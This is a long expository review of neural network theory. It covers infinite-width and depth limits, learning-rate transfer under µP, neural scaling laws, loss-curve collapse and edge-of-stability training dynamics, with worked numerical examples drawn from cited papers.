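At infinite width the terms with f²/n vanish, so the kernel λ stays constant and the output diverges whenever ηλ is greater than 2. A network with n = 10,000, η = 1.5, a starting output of 1 and a starting kernel of 2 has ηλ = 3. For the first few steps its output roughly doubles and changes sign, as it would at infinite width. By the seventh step the output has reached about −57, so f²/n is no longer small and λ is falling quickly. The output then shrinks to zero, and the kernel settles at about 0.15, less than a tenth of its initial value.

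A finite number of terms of an expansion in 1/n can't describe this, because the output grows to about √n before it falls. According to Bahri and colleagues, many realistic networks show the same pattern, called the catapult mechanism. It produces strong feature learning in a scaling that is expected to be lazy. This does not contradict Yang and Hu's classification, which applies when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. The catapult takes about log n steps, so it never happens in that limit.

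### Feature learning as a correction or as a limit

Roberts and Yaida find feature learning only in the finite-width corrections, whereas Yang and Hu find it at infinite width with the maximal update parameterization (µP). Both are right because they scale the network's output differently. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solvable linear network illustrates the comparison. For targets of size 1, training stretches the network's representation along the target direction by a factor of √(1 + γ₀²), where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning.

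In µP, γ₀ stays fixed as the network widens, so the stretching of the representation is part of the leading behaviour. At γ₀ = 1 the representation stretches by 41%, whether the width is 1,000 or infinite. In the lazy scaling, γ₀ = 1/√n, where n is the width, and the stretching is only a small correction. The stretch factor is √(1 + 1/n), or roughly 1 + 1/(2n), which gives a stretch of about 0.05% at a width of 1,000. This is only an estimate, since the formula leaves out other effects of order 1/n.

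A network in µP also has finite-size corrections, but to a limit in which the network already learns features. For any particular network, a theorist may start from either this limit or the frozen-kernel limit. If the representations barely move in training, the frozen kernel plus one correction is a good starting point. If they change by a large fraction, that expansion needs many terms, and each term requires far more quantities than the last. Measurements on trained networks can show which case applies.

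### When the order of the limits matters

If the width n and the depth L both go to infinity, the result may depend on how L compares with n. The plain linear network, for example, has no single infinite limit. If the width goes to infinity first, L/n goes to zero and every random network preserves the signal's length exactly. If the depth goes first, at fixed n, the mean logarithm of the length, −L/(2n), goes to minus infinity, so the signal shrinks to zero in a typical network. Its average squared length nevertheless stays at 1, because a very few networks amplify it enormously. If L/n is held at 1, the logarithm has a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.71.

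Residual networks behave better. Each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_{l−1} + c W_l φ(h_{l−1}).

The constant c is the branch scaling. If φ is linear, each layer multiplies the expected squared length by 1 + c². With c = 1, a network of 100 layers multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorists mainly study two choices of c that prevent this growth.

With c = 1/√L, the total factor is (1 + 1/L)^L, which approaches e, or about 2.72. The random weights still affect the signal in the limit, and it follows a random path through the layers, like a diffusing particle. With c = 1/L, the total factor (1 + 1/L²)^L approaches 1, so the initial random weights have no effect in the limit. Training can still affect the signal because its changes to different layers line up and add. The signal then changes smoothly from layer to layer, following an ordinary differential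 equation with depth in place of time.

The 1/√L scaling also stops the fluctuations from accumulating. Each layer now changes the logarithm of the signal's length by a random amount with variance of about 1/(Ln), so all L layers together contribute a variance of about 1/n. At a width of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.03 whether the network has 100 layers or 10,000. Since the variance doesn't depend on depth, the order of the limits should not matter. Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang proved in 2023 that the limits do commute for these networks before training, which means that every way of increasing n and L together leads to the same result.

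Their proof relied on the weights in different layers being independent. Training destroys this independence because each layer's gradient depends on the weights in all the others. Zhang and Hayou (2026) dealt with this problem in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, using 1/√L branches and µP for the width. They found that whether the limits commute depends on how convergence is defined. After any fixed number of ordinary gradient steps, the probability that the output differs noticeably from a common limit goes to zero, whichever size grows faster. But at fixed width, the average squared output after just one step diverges as the depth grows. In extremely rare initializations, the signal grows exponentially through the layers and makes the first update so large that these cases dominate the average.

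Engineers often use gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Zhang and Hayou proved that with clipping the average squared error also vanishes. The typical distance from the limit is then at most a constant times

1/√n + 1/√L.

In experiments, Zhang and Hayou increased width n and depth L along five paths, with depth ranging from twice the width to one-twentieth of it. The outputs approached a common value on synthetic data and HIGGS, a classification task from particle physics. The error from finite width fell as 1/√n, but the error from finite depth fell faster than the theorem guarantees, roughly as 1/L. Networks with each of five nonlinearities also converged over ten training steps, although the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't cover training that gets longer as the network grows, because its constant depends on the number of steps. For 1/L branches,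 they credit Chaintron, Chizat and Maass with an earlier proof that the limits commute during training.

### Reusing the same layer

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. In the infinite-width limit this makes no difference to the size of the signal, which behaves as if each step had fresh random weights. Seleznova (2026) worked out when this stops being true in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, for the linear recurrence h_t = W h_{t−1} with random complex weights of variance 1/n. The expected squared length after k steps, relative to its initial value, is exactly

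Q = n/((k+1)(k+2)) · [∏ⱼ (1 + j/n) − ∏ⱼ (1 − j/n)], with j running from 0 to k + 1.

The logarithm of the first product is roughly the sum of the terms j/n, which is k²/(2n). It remains small only if k is well below √n. When k = c√n and n is large, the formula becomes

Q = (2/c²) sinh(c²/2).

At width n = 10,000, √n is 100. The infinite-width prediction, Q = 1, is 4% too low after 100 steps and 45% too low after 200. The true value is about 10 after 300 steps and about 9,400 after 500. In a plain linear network with fresh weights in each of 500 layers, the average stays at exactly 1, and the length of the signal typically varies by only about 16%. Reusing W causes the growth, because any direction that W happens to amplify is amplified again at every step.

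This matters in practice because linear recurrences are used again in models for very long sequences. For the infinite-width picture to stay accurate over 10,000 steps, the width would have to be far more than 100 million. Seleznova argues that this helps explain why a standard initialisation, which is stable at infinite width, tends to fail in such models. The signal grows at least as fast with real weights, and in simulations it grew even faster with ReLU. The result is about untrained networks, so training might reduce the problem or make it worse.

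### Growing the data with the width

In the thermodynamic limit of a gas, the number of molecules and the volume both go to infinity while the density stays fixed. If the volume were fixed instead, the density would become infinite. Similarly, theorists can let P and n grow together with the ratio α = P/n fixed, which they call a proportional limit.

The simplest effect it reveals is a peak in the test error. Suppose a model has n frozen features, modelled as independent Gaussian numbers, and fits only its n output weights to P noisy labels by least squares. If the noise has variance σ² and α = P/n, the noise adds about σ²α/(1 − α) to the test error when α is below 1, and σ²/(α − 1) when α is above 1. Below α = 1, the test error also includes the part of the target that the model has too few examples to learn. For a width of 1,000, the noise term is about σ² at 500 examples, 9σ² at 900, 10σ²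 at 1,100 and σ² again at 2,000. Near α = 1, the model has barely enough weights to fit every label, and fitting them all requires large weights that magnify the noise. A theory that takes n to infinity at fixed P sets α to zero, so it doesn't include the peak.

A proportional limit can also unfreeze a lazy network. Consider Bayesian learning in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity,

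f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · x),

where each aᵢ has variance 1 and each entry of wᵢ has variance 1/d, with d the number of entries in the input. For given values of the aᵢ, the output is a Gaussian process with covariance q x · x′/d, where q = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ². Before the network sees data, the probability of q is roughly

exp(−(n/2)(q − ln q)),

which has its peak at q = 1. If the network must fit P labels exactly, and the inputs are linearly independent, the data multiply this by

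exp(−(P/2)(ln q + s/q)).

Here s compares the squared size of the labels with what the network would typically produce at q = 1. If P is fixed and n goes to infinity, the first factor wins and q stays at 1 whatever the labels are. If P grows in proportion to n, both exponents are of the same size, much as energy and entropy compete in the Curie–Weiss magnet. The most likely q then satisfies

q² − (1 − α)q − αs = 0.

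For labels with s = 4, this gives q = 1 at α = 0, 1.23 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 1 and 3.26 at α = 10. The network adapts to its data even though its width is infinite and its output is scaled by the lazy factor 1/√n.

The adaptation in this example is modest because only one overall scale changes, and no direction in the input becomes more important than another. The scale affects how uncertain the predictions are, and it affects their average only if the labels are noisy. µP allows much richer changes at fixed P. It is also unclear which ratio should stay fixed. A language model with a width of 10,000 and a trillion training tokens has P/n = 10⁸, which is far from order 1. The number of weights in a layer grows as n², and P/n² is 10⁴ for this model, so a limit in which the data grow as fast as the weights may be a closer match.

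## Do real networks behave like their infinite limits?

Many theorists assume that the networks people train are rough approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving a differential equation on a computer, which replaces continuous time with a grid of small steps. For example, the exact solution of dy/dt = −y, starting from y = 1, is 0.3679 at t = 1. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.3487, and 100 steps of 0.01 give 0.3660, so a grid ten times finer has about a tenth of the error. According to the hypothesis, a network's width and depth determine how fine its grid is, and the learning rate, batch size and amount of data may do so too.

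Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. It still implies that finite size typically makes performance worse and only saves resources such as memory and computation. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it.

A network could also be too far from its limit for the limit to describe it well. That would not refute the hypothesis, since the network could still be a coarse discretization of the limit, but it would make theories of the infinite limit much less useful.

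### Agreement between widths

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so experimenters train networks of increasing width and use the widest to approximate the limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues did this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), using µP, the scaling in which every layer keeps learning features as width grows. Their main experiments used each example once or a few times. The table gives the approximate width at which the loss curve came close to that of the widest networks.

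| Data | Network | Width | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | Convolutional, with residual connections | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet (a large set of photographs) | Convolutional, with residual connections | 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer, the usual design for language models | 4,000 | One pass |

For the convolutional networks, width is the number of channels in a layer. All three widths are realistic, and GPT-3's width is 12,288.

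Networks with equal losses could still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs on individual test examples. The outputs converged as the width grew, and so did the similarities K between representations. The attention matrices, which record how much a transformer draws on each earlier word when it processes the next, also converged. The weighted sums inside the neurons followed a bell curve before training but not after it in the image networks, where the new distribution was nearly the same at every large width. This is better evidence for the feature-learning limit than the loss curves are, because in the lazy limit the sums would still have followed a bell curve after training.

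On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, a network of a given width approximates the infinite-width limit only temporarily. All but the narrowest networks start on the same loss curve, but narrower ones fall behind sooner. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results are for a fixed training time and do not cover limits in which it grows with width. This gap is important because engineers usually train larger language models on more data.

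How long the agreement lasts also depends on the quantity being compared. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compared convolutional networks in µP with one of width 4,096. Over training time t, the gap in the loss grew faster than t^0.6, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel grew roughly as t². At these rates, ten times as much training multiplies the first gap by at least four and the second by about 100.

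The gap in sharpness, however, shrank towards zero. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable along any direction with curvature above 2/η, and training tends to raise the sharpness to about 2/η and keep it there. If the learning rate sets the sharpness, it makes sense that width has little effect on it.

Untrained networks are much easier to match to an infinite limit than trained ones. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) simulated one attention layer many times with random weights. At width 256, the outputs already followed the infinite-width distribution closely, even with 256 parallel attention heads. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from training.

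### Why narrow networks fall behind

Random initial weights add noise to a narrow network's outputs, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. Vyas and colleagues found that on the harder tasks, this averaging helped only a little, and a single wide network beat a whole ensemble of narrow ones. Narrow networks therefore share a systematic error that averaging does not remove, which the paper calls the bias of narrower width.

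They traced this bias in lazy networks that learned a quadratic polynomial. The kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast each part of the error decays, hardly changed with width. But in narrow networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so the target took longer to learn. Kernels taken from the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar pattern.

Vyas and colleagues also fitted the late-training loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 to the formula

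loss = C n^(−β) + D,

where n is the width and D is the loss at infinite width. The formula fitted very well, which suggests that a limit exists. But the exponent β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, the value that the first finite-size correction predicts for every task. Late in training, these networks seem to approach a limit in a way that an expansion in 1/n does not describe. The comparison with a grid is also less exact here, because the simple method used for dy/dt = −y has an error proportional to the step size for any well-behaved equation.

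With a small training set, the random part of the error can matter much earlier. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials of one hidden direction. At each setting they used 20 training sets and 20 random initializations, or 400 networks. The test error of the infinitely wide kernel falls as 1/P² on this task. A finite network has a random error on top, with a size of about 1/n. The two are equal when

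1/P² = 1/n, or P = √n,

apart from constants. The experiments agreed with this estimate. The number of examples at which randomness caused half of the test error grew roughly as √n, so a network 100 times wider could use only ten times as much data before reaching that point.

Feature learning delayed the onset. With a smaller output multiplier, networks of width 1,000 outperformed the infinite kernel over a middle range of P. With enough data, they too fell behind it, and averaging 20 of them then helped. Atanasov and colleagues attribute the delay to training, which strengthens the kernel along the target and so makes its random fluctuations matter less.

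The √n rule probably does not carry over to harder tasks. Finite-width effects appear early in polynomial regression because the infinite network learns that task quickly. If the infinite network's error fell only as 1/√P, the same reasoning would put the onset of these effects at P = n², or 100 million examples for a width of 10,000.

### Learning rates that carry over to larger networks

The best-known practical use of the infinite-width limit is choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that engineers fix before training. Finding the best learning rate takes many trial runs, which require too much computation for the largest models. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that engineers using µP can tune a small model and reuse its learning rate for a large one. In their experiments with transformers, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate fell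 with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, credits Yang and colleagues with showing this for models as large as GPT-3, but also cites later studies with mixed results for language and image models.

Under µP, the best learning rate should eventually settle because training approaches a limit as the network gets wider. This does not explain why it settles so early. Noci and colleagues point out that a network whose best learning rate has converged seems close to its limit, yet wider networks still train better, so the loss has not converged.

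Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, measured how the best learning rate and the loss change with width in small Llama-style language models trained on Wikitext-103 with Adam, a common optimiser. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at width 2,048, but the part of the loss that width can remove fell only as n^(−0.52), where n is the width. Widening the model 16-fold therefore cut that part by a factor of about 4.2, and halving the remainder would require a model nearly four times wider still.

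Part of the explanation is that the loss near its minimum is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so an error of δ raises the loss by only about δ². Suppose that at width n, the best learning rate differs from its limit by n^(−b) and the loss by n^(−a). Using the small model's learning rate on a very large one then raises the large model's loss by about n^(−2b). This increase becomes negligible compared with the benefit of width if 2b is greater than a. Ghosh and colleagues proved that under this condition, tuning a small model eventually makes better use of a fixed computing budget than tuning the large model directly.

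Hayou calculated the convergence of the learning rate for linear networks. After one step of gradient descent, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under µP the coefficient of η² shrinks as 1/√n, and those of higher powers shrink faster. For a single training example x with target y, and L trained layers, the output in the limit is

f(x) = η L y |x|²/d,

where |x| is the length of the input and d its number of entries. This equals y when η = d/(L|x|²), a value that does not depend on the width. At finite width the best learning rate is off by about 1/√n, or roughly 1% at a width of 10,000 if the constants are close to 1. By the parabola argument, the cost in loss is of order 1/n. Hayou also proved that the best learning rate converges after any fixed number of steps, for linear networks of any depth.

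Real training runs have many steps, and they often get longer as models grow. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, studied this case in a linear network with one trained layer. At width n, the extra loss from transferring the learning rate, relative to the gap in the loss, is about T/√n after T steps. Transfer is provably efficient if T grows more slowly than √n. For a width of 10,000, √n is only 100, and a typical language model needs far more steps than that. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the theorem does not imply that transfer fails in longer runs.

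Sakai and Imaizumi also give an example in which the best learning rate converges, but the extra loss from transferring it does not become negligible relative to the loss gap. If all the training inputs are perpendicular and equally long, the infinite network can fit them exactly in one step. The extra loss and the loss gap then both shrink as n^(−T). This failure is mostly harmless because both are tiny after a few steps.

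### What has converged at small width

Sharpness might explain the early convergence, because it limits how large a learning rate can be. Noci and colleagues found that sharpness was nearly independent of width under µP, where the learning rate transferred. Under the lazy scaling, sharpness fell as the network widened, and the learning rate did not transfer. This pattern suggests a link, but the largest stable learning rate is not always the best one, and Ghosh and colleagues consider the link unclear.

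Ghosh and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation. They divided the reduction in loss at each training step among directions in each weight matrix. The 60 directions with the greatest effect accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The additional improvement in wider models came mainly from the other directions, especially late in training. Changing the learning rate had less effect on their contribution, so the top 60 largely determined the best learning rate.

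If this is right, a few collective quantities converge early as width grows and control the choice of learning rate, while the loss also depends on a long tail that converges slowly. In a smaller experiment on images, the leading directions corresponded to easy examples and the tail to hard ones. Ghosh and colleagues call their evidence qualitative, but results with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over many directions, support this explanation. With Muon, the leading directions were less stable across widths, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably worse than the best one for the largest models.

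Learning-rate transfer can also fail with µP and Adam. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell whether a random input with 64 entries was longer than the median length. The best learning rate kept changing as width grew to 16,384, converging too slowly for tuning on small models to give an advantage. They suspect that two-layer networks of practical width can't approximate this task well. On another synthetic task, the best learning rate looked stable and then shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. A learning rate that looks stable across the tested widths may therefore still change at larger ones.

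In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyzed a solvable model of deep linear networks trained on random data, in which the width n, the number of examples and the input dimension d grow together in fixed ratios. Wider networks do better in this model because the test loss contains a random error proportional to d/n, and because narrow networks learn more slowly on average. In the same model, µP keeps the strength of feature learning constant as the network widens, and the best learning rate barely changes.

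This theory is also simpler than Bordelon and Pehlevan's earlier one for nonlinear networks. It averages over the examples, so each of its similarity functions depends only on two training times, rather than on two training times and two inputs. For 1,000 training steps, each function has a million entries, compared with a trillion in the earlier theory with 1,000 examples. However, the new theory only covers networks that compute linear functions of their input.

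### Which limit applies to depth?

Learning rates can also transfer across depth, but it is less clear whether real residual networks approximate the infinite limit with branches scaled by 1/√L or the one with branches scaled by 1/L. Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear theory reproduces transfer with 1/√L scaling. Noci and colleagues observed this transfer in experiments with one layer per residual block, but not with several layers per block, as in transformers.

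Simon and colleagues, citing Nolan Dey and colleagues (2025), report that the two scalings lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. They consider it an open question which limit is more important. Transfer across depth is therefore useful to engineers, but it does not identify one infinitely deep network that all deep networks resemble.

### When the batch is larger than the width

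Even when learning rates transfer across widths, the infinite-width limit may not describe training. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that a central assumption of µP fails early in the training of LLaMA language models.

The assumption concerns how strongly an update to the weights changes a neuron's output. With one training example, gradient descent moves the weights wᵢ exactly along the input x, so the change has its full effect on wᵢ · x. With a batch of B unrelated examples, the other B − 1 examples also change wᵢ · x. Each of their effects is weaker by a factor of about 1/√n, because random inputs are nearly perpendicular. But their random sum grows as √B, so together they outweigh the example's own effect by about

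√(B/n).

The limit behind µP keeps the batch size B fixed while the width n grows, so this ratio goes to zero. In the LLaMA experiments, a batch contained 1,048,576 tokens. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the ratio would be about 23 if the examples were unrelated. Early in training, the examples' gradients are similar and µP's assumption roughly holds, but it stops holding as the gradients become less similar.

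Kosson and colleagues found that after this early phase, wide and narrow networks needed weight updates of the same size relative to the weights. µP makes these relative updates smaller in wide networks. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at every step, can correct this. In the long run, the updates grow the weights as fast as the decay shrinks them, and the relative update is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times wider, µP divides η by 16, so the relative update becomes four times smaller. Multiplying λ by 16 restores it. In longer runs, the learning rate transferred well with this adjustment, known as independent weight decay, and poorly when λ stayed fixed.

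On this account, µP mainly helps by making the first updates smaller. Kosson and colleagues got much of the same benefit without µP by raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, although the schedule had to be chosen carefully and was less stable at high learning rates. Their results weaken the argument that learning rates transfer because real networks are close to the µP limit. A different limit, in which batch size grows with width, might still describe these models.

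Large language models are probably not yet close to any known infinite limit. Their loss is still improving with width, their batches are much larger than their widths, and they train for far longer than the theorems cover. But some of their properties have nearly converged. The best learning rate can be stable from a width of about 128, at least with Adam, and sharpness can stay the same across widths throughout training. Losses and individual predictions also agree across widths for a whole run on easy image tasks, but on text they agree only early in training or at widths in the thousands. The infinite limit is therefore a reasonable guide to how a network learns the easier and larger part of its task, but not to its final loss.

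### Does finite size ever help?

Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that bigger networks are not always better, because an infinitely wide Bayesian network with a fixed kernel cannot learn representations. This objection applies only to the lazy limit, so it does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis.

Vyas and colleagues found a counterexample within µP. They trained networks repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, and averaged networks of the same width to remove the randomness of initialization. Some ensembles of narrower networks did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones, presumably because narrow networks are worse at memorising false labels. Engineers can limit memorisation in other ways, such as stopping training earlier, so this benefit probably doesn't require finite width. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such cases arise only when networks train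 on the same data more than once.

Finite networks may also differ from their infinite limits in how much they forget. A network that learns several tasks in sequence tends to get worse at the earlier ones. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that extra width reduces this forgetting when feature learning is weak and increases it when feature learning is strong. The strength of feature learning is adjustable, so an infinite network with weaker feature learning might remember as well as a narrower one with strong feature learning. But the infinite networks in these experiments showed a trade-off between learning new tasks and remembering old ones, so weakening feature learning could make them worse at new tasks.

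Narrow layers seem to help in some language models. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) tested models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters that had a bottleneck, a set of layers narrower than the rest. They outperformed models of uniform width with the same number of parameters, and needed less computation and memory. The paper suggests that the bottleneck may force the network to use its representations more evenly. If so, narrowness itself would be useful. But with the total number of parameters fixed, narrowing some layers makes others wider, and the gain could come from the wider layers. A direct test would compare the bottleneck model with one whose layers are all as wide as the bottleneck model's widest layer.

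## Which simple laws do trained networks obey?

Theorists have not yet derived a limit that covers a large language model trained on trillions of tokens, but researchers have found regularities by measuring trained networks. Physics has often advanced this way. For example, Kepler described how the planets move decades before Newton explained why they move that way.

### Loss against size, data and compute

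The best-known regularity concerns the test loss. Within one family of designs, it falls as a power of the number of weights N, the amount of training data P (counted in tokens for a language model) and the computation C. A common formula combines the first two:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/P^b.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model could not predict the next word with certainty. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit E, A, B and the exponents a and b to the measured losses. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total computation C is roughly 6NP. If engineers divide each amount of computation well between model size and data, the loss above E is also a power of C.

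Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote a law of this kind that Microsoft AI fitted to its own language models:

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 (C/10²²)^(−0.177).

When computation increases tenfold, the second term falls to 0.67 times its previous value, and halving it takes about 50 times as much computation. The loss falls from 1.124 at 10²² operations to 0.981 at 10²³ and 0.885 at 10²⁴.

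Leaving out the constant E and fitting a plain power law to the first two of these losses would give an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.177. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that this mistake can make exponents look less than half as large as they are. They also fitted exponential curves to the same losses to check whether a power law is the right shape. The power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller when only the data varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when only the model size varied.

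The formula that combines model size and data is less well supported. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fits much worse than separate power laws for size and data, each with constants that change with the other variable.

### Loss curves that coincide

Most theorems about infinite width hold training time fixed, but narrow networks behave less like wide ones as training goes on. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, studied what happens when size and training time grow together. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million weights to predict the next token in chess games and in images, and gave each model the amount of data that makes the best use of computation. The loss curves for all sizes coincided once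 the researchers subtracted E from each curve, divided the result by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed.

With a constant learning rate, this collapse follows from the power laws. In suitable units, the loss above E after t tokens is

t^(−μ) + N^(−ν).

For a fixed amount of computation, which means a fixed product tN, the sum is smallest when μt^(−μ) = νN^(−ν). At the end of well-planned training, the first term is therefore r = ν/μ times the second, whatever the size of the model. At an earlier fraction x of training, the first term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), so the rescaled loss is

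(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1).

The rescaled loss no longer depends on N. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, every model has a rescaled loss of 1.5 a quarter of the way through training. If larger models train for longer than is optimal under the best plan, the ratio of the two terms changes with N and the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this with the chess models. When they made the data grow as N^1.2 instead of N^1.02, the curves visibly no longer collapsed onto one another, although such changes hardly affect the final losses.

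Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the loss curves are then no longer sums of powers, but they still collapsed. For up to the last half of training, models of different sizes agreed more closely than repeated runs of the same model usually do. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to dividing each curve by its own run's final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually still has a high loss at the end, so the division cancels most of the random variation, and a low learning rate adds little more. Their explanation of the collapse assumes the power laws and doesn't explain them.

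*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the collapse also occurs in larger models, with up to 3.9 billion weights. For their curves to collapse, the models must have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight, and the same timescale, measured as a fraction of the run, which the learning rate and weight decay together determine. The Llama 2 models differ in the last two, and their curves do not collapse. Bergsma and colleagues used the collapse to find a fault in the arithmetic of a 1.8-billion-weight run well before its raw loss curve began to rise.

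Bu and colleagues tested whether the collapse could be used to forecast a large model's losses. They used the loss curves of Microsoft AI's smaller models, its law for final losses, and the first three of 95 recorded checkpoints from a model with 2.8 trillion weights. They predicted the losses at the large model's other checkpoints with an average error of 0.34%, and its final loss to within 0.3%, extrapolating about 130-fold in computation. These percentages somewhat overstate the forecast's accuracy, because training can reduce only the part of the loss above E. According to Microsoft's law, that part is only about 0.11 of this model's final loss of 0.80, so an error of 0.3% in the whole is about 2% of the reducible part, which is still very accurate.

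### Where the exponents come from

Many explanations start from the geometry of the data. Suppose natural images lie on a surface of d dimensions within the much larger space of all possible pixel values. Suppose also that a model with N weights can fit about N patches of this surface separately. Each patch is then about N^(−1/d) wide, and the error falls as a power of that width. Halving the width takes four times as many weights if d is 2, and about a million times as many if d is 20. This would explain why the exponents are small for complicated data.

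Other explanations start from how often features or skills occur in the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small model to compress inputs into n numbers and reconstruct them. The inputs contained up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. If the model gives each of the n most common features its own dimension and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. When the i-th feature has frequency i^(−s), with s above 1, that total is about n^(1−s). A power law in the feature frequencies therefore produces a power law in the loss, while other frequency distributions do not. Similarly, in a related model, many abruptly learned skills add up to a smooth curve.

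A model can also store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In n dimensions, the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction is 1/n on average. These overlaps cause the errors, so the loss falls as 1/n. Liu and colleagues found this exponent of 1 for many distributions of feature frequencies, though not for very uneven ones. In four families of open language models with 100 million to 70 billion weights, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The overlaps in the output layer also fell roughly as 1/n.

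The overlaps are good evidence that these models use superposition. The exponent is weaker evidence, because depth grows along with width in these families. When the teams of Ghosh and Vyas varied the width, they measured exponents that were not close to 1. Liu and colleagues also left out the layers that process the representations, and they argue only loosely that these layers contribute a loss of similar size.

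Power laws in the data are not necessary for power-law losses either. Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences by random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points, in which neither the connections nor the walks contain a power law. Two-layer transformers trained on these sequences still had power-law losses, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Even a learner that estimates the probability of each move by counting has an average excess loss that falls as 1/P. The existence of a power law may therefore need no special explanation, but its particular exponent does.

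Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data without fitting it to any loss curve. Their theory needs two properties of a text collection. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance k between them, as k^(−g). The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as more of the preceding tokens are known, as k^(−h) for k tokens. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the correlations is about 1/√P, so a model can detect them only up to the distance where k^(−g) = P^(−1/2), which is

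k = P^(1/(2g)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this range, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at that distance, and the loss above the floor falls as

P^(−h/(2g)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.88 and h = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, g = 0.94 and h = 0.265 give 0.141. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 42 times as much data for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. The losses of GPT-2-style transformers matched both predictions within the errors over most of the range tested, and those of Llama-style models matched the prediction for the stories.

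This improves on fitting curves, but it applies only when data alone limits performance, so it gives no exponent for model size or computation. Measuring h requires a trained network because no dataset is large enough to count every long sequence, though several network designs gave the same value. The experiments reached distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models have contexts of 100,000 or more. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings.

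### Curvature at the edge of stability

A second law is the tendency of sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, to settle near 2/η. It applies to full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step and so has no randomness after initialisation. Along one direction near a minimum, the loss is approximately λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step gives

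x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At λ = 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still converge to it. At λ = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times its original size.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that networks usually reach a sharpness of 2/η without diverging, although the reasoning above suggests that training must diverge unless the sharpness stays below this value. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, which Simon and colleagues reproduce for three designs and several learning rates, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it, a regime called the edge of stability.

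Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow one training run with η = 0.01. The sharpness passed 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude, and the loss rose. The sharpness then fell below 200, and the oscillations died away. This cycle repeated, but the loss kept falling over longer periods.

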